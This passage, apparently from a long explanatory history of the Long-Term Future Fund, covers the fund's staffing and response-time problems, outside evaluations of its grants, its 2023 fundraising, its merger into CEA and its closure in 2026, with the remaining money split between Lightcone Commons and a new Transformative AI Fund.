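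Joel Becker, who made grants through Manifund, suggested training junior staff to spot possible harms and having a senior manager check only the risky grants. Sanjay, from the charity research group SoGive, reported that juniors had done much of the work in its grants programme and that seniors rarely wanted to revive an application a junior would have rejected. Parikh pointed out that SoGive had received 26 applications, while the LTFF received about 1,000 a year. Still, Parikh had become keener on creating junior positions.

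Becca Kagan, a former manager, wanted people with more time and less expertise for another reason. Kagan thought busy managers leaned on their personal networks, so the fund could easily support effective altruists and rationalists but was much less likely to spot promising people it didn't know. New organisations with large budgets also took too long to evaluate. Kagan had left because of work on the board of Effective Ventures after the FTX collapse, then became sceptical of moving money mostly within existing social circles with so little supervision, and so did not return. If Kagan was right, the staffing problem affected which projects got money as well as how long they waited for it.

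Parikh, the only long-standing full-time employee, was also acting chair of the infrastructure fund, whose chair had left before anyone found a successor. Bergal was due to leave in October. Although the decision was not hers, she advised the LTFF to go back to application rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, especially a full-time chair, within a few months.

Austin, of Manifund, asked what sort of person the fund wanted as chair. Zhang's answer, in the thread by Linch and colleagues, put three qualities first:

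- Deep technical knowledge, particularly of alignment. Zhang's understanding was that new scientific fields do best when the people directing the money are good scientists, even if they aren't the very best.
- Reliability, because a slow chair holds up everyone else. Zhang attributed some of the fund's past trouble to Bergal's real doubt about whether an hour spent on it did more good than an hour at Open Philanthropy.
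- Good general judgement, for hiring and setting policy as well as for grants.

Integrity mattered just as much, but Zhang thought it was less rare among people who had the other qualities. He ruled himself out because his health and past record made him too unreliable, and because his technical understanding was not deep enough.

It is hard to find people who meet both of the first two requirements. Those who know alignment best also have the most reason to spend their time on research, as Bergal had found when she tried to recruit them.

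### How Zhang ranked the fund

Sempere also asked how the managers thought the LTFF compared with other funders. Zhang said that a competent field would have detailed estimates of this and careful reviews of past grants, and that theirs did not. He guessed that the fund's marginal grants did at least as much good per dollar as those of any other large longtermist grantmaker.

| Funder | Zhang's view of the LTFF's marginal grants | His reasons |
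|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Better before about 2021, similar in 2021 and 2022, noticeably better since June 2023 | The LTFF was shorter of money in the first and last periods; in between it tried to apply the same bar |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Noticeably better | That fund made some rather bad grants, with no sign of more great ones to make up for them |
| Future Fund | Better | It tried to move a lot of money quickly, and had the same pattern of bad grants |
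| Longview and other medium-sized funders | Probably better | They aimed to match Open Philanthropy's marginal grants, under extra constraints |
| Lightspeed Grants | Too soon to tell | Habryka's new programme shared applicants and evaluators with the LTFF, but had more work than it expected |
| Manifund | Too soon to tell | It was new |

The advantage over Open Philanthropy is little evidence of the managers' judgement, because a fund that can afford only its best applications will have better marginal grants than a richer one that chooses equally well. Zhang expected the two funding bars to be about level again by October if the fundraising went well.

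His case against the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund does concern judgement, but it rests on his own opinion of their grants. He referred readers to his post on adverse selection, where many of the examples were projects that other funders had later supported. An LTFF manager can more easily notice when another funder supports a project the LTFF turned down for good reason than when the LTFF funds one that others were right to refuse.

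Zhang also gave two pieces of evidence that did not depend on his view of particular grants. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had both given the LTFF money to pass on, and as far as he knew the LTFF had never done the same for them. He conceded that this might only mean his fund was more power-hungry or less humble. The second piece of evidence pointed the other way. No institution had offered to fill the gap in the LTFF's budget, though the fund was also trying to become more independent of institutions like these.

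He also said that the fund was slow, seldom told applicants why it had rejected them, and gave even successful ones little advice. It was less well known than Open Philanthropy, so it probably lost some applicants, and it did very little for its donors. He suspected that it was also a less enjoyable place to evaluate grants. Applicants could learn to write what its managers wanted to read, a risk that the Survival and Flourishing Fund reduced by changing its evaluators regularly. Zhang thought the LTFF's openness about its reasoning increased this risk but was worth it.

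### What outsiders found

The earliest outside check was by Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, who looked at grants from the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere searched briefly for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and judged whether the project had done as well as expected. Five grants were left out because of possible conflicts of interest. The other 23 came to $803,650:

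| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, which felt disappointing but might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes. The rate in the table is slightly higher. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. If all six unknown projects had gone well, the rate would have been 74%. Some of them may have, because when Sempere followed up with a few recipients who had nothing online, some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

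One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. Sempere noted that the important question, whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, was still uncertain. Grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed did significantly better than the rest.

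The review is weak evidence about the fund in 2023, because commenters were already saying in 2021 that the fund had changed a great deal since 2018.

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity and recommends where to send it, evaluated the LTFF in 2023. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* named the LTFF a top-rated fund, and Giving What We Can decided to give it half the budget of its own new Risks and Resilience Fund. The researchers thought that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, and that it could use plenty more money. They knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. They also found that the fund replied slowly and gave thin written reasoning for grants, and they attributed both faults mainly to the difficulty of keeping up with applications, much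 as Carey and Bergal had.

The other half of the budget went to a fund run by Longview, which advises large donors. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, compared the two funds and found no justifiable reason to prefer either for an extra dollar. Longview made fewer and larger grants, mostly to established organisations, and had less room to improve its processes. The LTFF was more likely to support projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded. Townsend had once suspected that some of the LTFF's small grants were more cost-effective than Longview's typical grant, a view close to Zhang's, but gave it up after studying both funds.

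This does not prove that the two were equally good. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, and Townsend acknowledged that the team had limited expertise in the field. Experts often disagreed about whether a grant in this area did good or harm. Giving What We Can and EA Funds were also both part of Effective Ventures. In the evaluation, Giving What We Can mostly checked whether the fund chose grants sensibly, and did not determine how much good the grants had done.

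The fund had in some ways made its grants harder for outsiders to check. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed reports on grants because the managers were overwhelmed, and had let some recipients stay anonymous. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 11% of the money the fund recommended was for grants it did not report publicly. Bergal thought this was worth it for the better grants it made possible. A commenter called Larks objected that the LTFF was especially poorly suited to anonymous grants, because it raised money from the public and so was keeping the information from its own donors.

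In their August appeal, Linch and calebp wrote that the fund's grants looked about as good, when it made them, as Open Philanthropy's grants in AI safety and community building, but admitted in a footnote that this was "a pretty loose statement". They promised a more thorough comparison, in which outside investigators would review past grants, compare their impact with that of Open Philanthropy's grants, and work out which kinds had done the most good. How extensive the reviews would be depended partly on how much money EA Funds could raise for its running costs. EA Funds does not appear to have published any results.

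## From the fundraising drive to the fund's closure in 2026

The fund got most of the money it had asked for, but not until Christmas. By 13 September 2023, a few days after the last answers in the question session, donors had given about $1.1M. Open Philanthropy's match brought the total to $3.3M. Over six months, that was about $550,000 a month, a little over half of the $1M a month the managers wanted. Donations then slowed. By the fund's next progress report, in November, donors had given about $1.28M of the $1.75M that Open Philanthropy would match, only $180,000 more than in September.

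The rest came during the giving season. On 21 December the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) announced that the match was full. Its dashboard still showed $3.34M of the $3.5M, but a few donations not yet listed there would cover the difference. The full match brought the total to at least $5.25M, against a target of $6.2M. The infrastructure fund had the same offer from Open Philanthropy but had filled only $1.3M of it, which suggests that donors cared more about what the LTFF funded than about the match itself.

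### Did the funding bar come down by October?

Zhang had predicted in September that the LTFF's funding bar would be about level with Open Philanthropy's by October if the fundraising went well. This can be roughly checked against the November post, in which Parikh described ten fictional projects as examples of what the fund had narrowly rejected. Each was based on one to three real applications from the previous three months, and together they would have cost $467,000.

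One near miss was $50,000 for nine months of work on lie detectors for language models. The applicant had two workshop papers and a fairly successful earlier LTFF grant. In August, the managers had described a researcher whose earlier grant had produced little as an example of someone they would fund only if they had $7.5M for six months. So in November the fund was still rejecting people with better records than that. Other near misses were $25,000 for a study of how Australia would cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, and $10,000 for an immigration lawyer so that a British policy researcher could take a US government job.

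These cases are fictional and hand-picked, but the fund's later report on its grants suggests the same thing. The Long-Term Future Fund reported that the bar peaked around September 2023 and was back to roughly its early-2023 level by spring 2024. That level had been 2.5 on the managers' scale. Zhang's forecast therefore seems to have been right about the direction but too early by at least a month or two, though the fund had only about half its money in October, so his condition had not really been met. The managers could also only guess at Open Philanthropy's side of the comparison. In November, Parikh was still asking other grantmakers whether the rejected projects were better or worse than the weakest ones they funded.

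A reader asked whether the fund ever offered such applicants less money so that they would meet its funding bar. The reply was that it did so fairly regularly, but that many applicants had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive. Parikh also wrote in a footnote that he was seriously considering a study of what established organisations would do with extra money. If they would use it better, the fund might stop concentrating on small projects, which took more work per dollar to evaluate.

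### The search for a chair

Bergal's departure in October left the Long-Term Future Fund without a permanent chair. That autumn the fund advertised for a full-time chair at $120,000 to $240,000 a year, starting with a three-month trial. It planned to interview about 30 candidates and give them paid test tasks. Zhang guessed that a good chair could add between $500,000 and $5 million of value a year through better decisions and new donors.

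In the advertisement for a new chair, the managers admitted to "significant strategic confusion". They disagreed about whether the fund should be longtermist or try to prevent catastrophes in the near and medium term, and about how much to focus on AI. They also disagreed about whether to be more openly antagonistic to the big AI companies, and whether independent research was a better use of money than established organisations. The median reply time was 28 days, and some replies took much longer, so response times had not visibly improved since the dispute in September.

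By 21 November the fund had evaluated a first batch of candidates, but it does not seem to have hired any. In the fund's next report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues called the advertisement "mostly a historical curiosity", since the fund was no longer looking at new applications for the job. They listed Parikh as fund chair at the top of the report and as interim chair further down. Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time. In July 2026 Habryka was still introducing Parikh as head of the LTFF, and also as managing director of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a separate fund for AI safety.

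### What the fund paid for in 2023 and 2024

The report covered the eleven months from May 2023 to March 2024, so it took in the worst of the shortage and the start of the recovery. The totals that Zhang, Parikh and colleagues gave in *May 2023 to March 2024* can be set beside those that Bergal and colleagues gave for the sixteen months before:

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
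|---|---|---|
| Paid out | $12.16M | $5.36M |
| Paid out per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Average grant | $37,000 | $38,000 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The fund coped by roughly halving its acceptance rate rather than cutting the size of its grants. Spending recovered late. The dated grants in the report total about $165,000 for September 2023, the lowest month, and $1.1M for March 2024.

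Zhang and colleagues did not break the total down by cause, but adding up the individual grants shows that roughly nine-tenths went to AI. Biosecurity got about $166,000, including a single anonymous grant of $127,000. Rationality meetups and training materials got more, at $225,000. These sums leave out thirteen grantees who asked the fund not to report their grants at all. Together they received $529,819, about 10% of the money, which was much the same share as before. Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of such secrecy. He suspected that some people asked for anonymity because disclosing their funding source was inconvenient, although the policy was meant for sensitive personal matters and dangerous information.

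The fund's $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which runs websites for people new to AI safety, complicates the earlier point about averaging scores. One manager strongly supported it, but two others who looked at it in detail were not convinced that it met the bar, partly because the group was running about fifteen projects at once. The grant passed in a vote. Zhang explained that the fund leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, on the theory that this finds more big successes than consensus does.

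The most striking results came from interpretability, where the fund had supported Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham. They used sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Anthropic later published similar work, which attracted much more attention. Zhang thought the combined research was among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, but a senior researcher who saw a draft objected strongly, arguing that only Anthropic's work had given enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found this plausible and said he lacked the technical knowledge to judge. He also believed that Anthropic had hired some of the fund's grantees in this area.

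The fund raised its bar for new interpretability grants because other funders and employers had become interested in the field. When a reader asked why there was so little policy work on the list, the fund replied that it received few policy applications, that established policy organisations could take on many potential applicants, and that its association with effective altruism made its policy grants harder to publicise.

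### The case for carrying on

In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund appealed to donors again, publishing nine more fictional projects that ranged from $6,000 for a programmer's weekend research to $175,000 for three years of a doctorate on predicting the behaviour of AI systems. Two of the nine were in biosecurity, so the September 2023 decision to spend nearly everything on alignment had evidently lapsed. This time the list mixed projects that had narrowly passed with others that had narrowly failed, and a reader complained that it didn't show which were which. The complaint is fair, but the distinction matters less to someone deciding whether to donate, since projects just above and just below the bar should be about equally good.

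In its second appeal, the Long-Term Future Fund argued that something like it had to exist because no other funder did all of its work at a reasonable scale. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to run from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars into the low millions, too large for someone who needed $40,000. Schmidt Futures had a new programme on the science of AI safety, but it excluded catastrophic risks. Manifund took small projects, but no funder was obliged to look at any given one, and applicants had to make their case in public. The fund also wanted to pay for some technical researchers outside the AI companies, because people hoping for a job at a company are less likely to criticise it.

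The argument was weakest on career changes, as the fund more or less conceded. Training programmes such as MATS (formerly SERI MATS) and BlueDot Impact now provided much of the support for these, and companies and governments were hiring junior researchers earlier. The fund expected to support fewer beginners and more people with some training. More than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to the fund for money.

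The managers had also become less ambitious about funding, arguing for a minimum of "well over $1M annually" instead of $1M a month. They reasoned that $1M pays for ten people for a year at $100,000 each. Many of the projects that people had proposed as replacements for the fund since early 2022 had never started, and others had closed or turned out narrower than planned.

The fund still accepted applications all year round, although Bergal had advised it to return to rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff. It gave no new figure for reply times, admitting only that they varied and that the whole field was failing to meet the need for urgent funding.

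### The merger with CEA

Effective Ventures was closing down, so EA Funds and CEA both had to leave it. In spring 2025 they announced that they would leave as a single organisation, called CEA, with a target date of 1 July, reversing their 2020 separation. EA Funds had two full-time employees to handle more than $10M a year in several countries under complicated rules, while CEA had an operations team and was expanding it.

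The announcement listed two drawbacks. Grantmakers inside CEA might favour CEA's interests, and projects that competed with CEA could find it harder to get money. CEA would also have a large new project to manage. Money given to each fund would stay with that fund, and its managers would keep recommending grants, subject to CEA's legal checks. Open Philanthropy was still helping to pay EA Funds' running costs, and the two organisations expected this to continue through its support for CEA. The independence that Parikh and Zabel had arranged in 2023 therefore covered only the money for grants.

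The merger delayed applicants again. EA Funds stopped processing new grants for June and July, and would not process requests sent after 9 May until 1 August at the earliest. Someone who applied on 10 May would wait almost twelve weeks, compared with the eight weeks previously promised. According to a footnote to the announcement, CEA would consider renaming a fund if its staff changed a great deal, and it thought, correctly as it turned out, that this was most likely to happen to the LTFF.

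### Why the managers closed it

Parikh announced the closure in August 2026. By then the fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35M, with over a third of that money granted in the sixteen months to April 2023. The fund did not close for lack of money. It still had about $3.7M, nearly four times its reserve in July 2023.

Speaking for himself, Parikh gave his reasons in the EA Funds announcement. Other funders had set up large programmes for technical safety, career changes, policy and building the field. Less than two years earlier, the fund had expected funding gaps in much the same areas to remain. The managers also had other work they considered more valuable, such as Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

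The third reason was the difficulty of making certain grants within CEA. Some of the grants Parikh was keenest on went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to political advocacy, and these brought legal complications and risks to CEA's reputation. They took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he had started adjusting which grants he would consider to fit what CEA could handle. He thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but not one he wanted to make himself. The case for the merger in spring 2025 had been that CEA would make grants like these easier to process, but for Parikh at least, that benefit had not been enough.

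He also defended the part-time arrangement that Bergal, Kagan and many applicants had blamed for the fund's troubles. He wrote that full-time staff are better at processing many small applications, but they spend little time building organisations or doing research, and so rarely develop the deep views needed to back a good idea that everyone else has overlooked. He thought the field needed people who could notice neglected considerations and change course quickly, and that a shortage of evaluators' hours was not the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. This argument has some merit, but it concerns which grants a fund picks and doesn't address how long applicants wait for an answer.

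EA Funds could have given the LTFF's name to a new team. Parikh thought that would be misleading, since the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. The managers instead divided the remaining money in two:

- About $2.8M would go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, with the LTFF's managers making the final decisions. Most of it would pass through the first round of Lightcone Commons.
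- About $0.9M would go to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds was launching the same day, as a seed grant.

The seed grant is slightly at odds with the reason for retiring the name, because if donors had trusted particular managers, a quarter of their money was now going to people they had not chosen. Parikh answered that a fund starting from nothing would have to raise money before it could promise any, and that individuals with early projects still needed somewhere to apply at any time without an introduction. Dividing the money also let the managers spend it without lowering their bar much.

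### How Lightcone Commons divides money

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses the S-Process, a method developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Funders had already used the method to give away over $100M. Each evaluator ranks projects and states how much money each should get before the next one becomes an equally good use of money. A funder can rank projects in the same way, or rank evaluators and let them choose. Zvi Mowshowitz, a first-round evaluator, described the result in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* as everyone taking turns giving to the best opportunity they have left.

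When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose the LTFF, with $2M, wants to give a project up to $150,000, and a funder with $10M wants to give it up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 one to five, so the LTFF pays about $16,700. The LTFF then pays the last $50,000 alone, for a total of about $66,700. The rule is meant to fix a common problem. Lightcone Commons says on its website that donors prefer to go last, because every project someone else pays for leaves them more money for the things only they care about.

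Nobody can veto another funder's grant, so one enthusiastic funder can still back a project that everyone else distrusts, as Zhang warned in his post on adverse selection. But funders can read all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit money, which is close to the private channel between grantmakers that Scott Alexander had asked for in 2023. The platform can also arrange grants to individuals, companies and political organisations, the kinds of grants that had caused trouble at CEA.

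It does bring back application rounds, one every three months. People who applied by 23 August 2026 were due an answer around 23 October, and later applicants around 23 January 2027, so someone who missed the first deadline by a day would wait five months. For urgent cases, funders can give a trusted person a budget to spend immediately. If the project also wins support in the next round, the first money allocated to it refills that budget.

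Habryka expected $15M to $25M in the first round. His tentative list of funders included $10M from Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $2M each from the LTFF and the ARM Fund. It also included about $5M from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, who had funded over $1B of its grants. The LTFF was going to share the cost of some of its last grants with Moskovitz three years after separating from Open Philanthropy, though each controlled its own money. The platform has since announced on its website that the first round's grants are decided.

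Parikh and Habryka were both evaluators in that round. Lightcone normally charges funders 3% and pays evaluators another 2%, a total of $100,000 on $2M. It waived both fees for the LTFF to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the closure post approved of the waiver but thought it didn't address the larger problem, bias in who gets the money. The field is so small that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

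The objection seems right, and it applied to the LTFF long before 2026. Kagan had made a similar one about grants within existing social circles. Routing the money through Lightcone added a new difficulty, because Habryka was helping to decide how to spend the LTFF's last $2M or so while running the platform that received it. A well-funded first round would help that platform whether or not it charged a fee. But his tentative list came to more than $20M even without the LTFF, so the round hardly depended on the LTFF's money.

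### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund has the full-time leadership that the LTFF had looked for in 2023. Its head is Lowe Lundin, who previously ran the AI grants programme at the Astralis Foundation, and Parikh is an adviser. EA Funds said in the launch post that it was also advertising for a full-time officer to work on grants with Lundin and was about to hire someone to run operations across all its funds. The new fund is modelled on the Animal Welfare Fund, which EA Funds said had grown recently mainly because its chair went full-time and hired a strong team.

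Lundin's fund covers technical AI safety, AI governance and work that supports them, such as forecasting. It accepts applications at any time and expects most grants to be under $150,000. It will not fund biosecurity or nuclear security except where they overlap with AI, which leaves out projects like the Australian study on the November 2023 list.

EA Funds named quick and reliable replies as one of the new fund's top priorities, but it declined to promise a specific reply time until it could meet one, and it warned that replies would be slower at first. Withholding a promise was probably wise after the trouble over the LTFF's eight-week promise, although applicants have nothing to plan around yet. The fund also promised quarterly reports with figures on reply times, grant totals by cause and size, and explanations of representative grants. The totals will include private grants that the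 public database leaves out. The first report is due before the end of 2026.

Its case to donors is almost the reverse of the LTFF's in 2023. EA Funds expects people who have grown rich from AI to give a great deal of money soon, and cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff of $37B to $100B a year in extra giving. It thinks the field lacks organisations able to use the money, and these often start with a grant of about $25,000. The prediction depends heavily on AI companies keeping their value, and the LTFF's own shortage of money had begun with the collapse of a single crypto company. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely an 80% fall in AI companies' value was within two years, and suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were heavily exposed to one too.

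Giving What We Can decided its favourable evaluation of the LTFF could not carry over to a fund with a new team and scope. Longview was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, so Giving What We Can was losing both funds it had relied on in this area since 2023. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027. Until then, donors can give to it through Giving What We Can's website, but without a recommendation.
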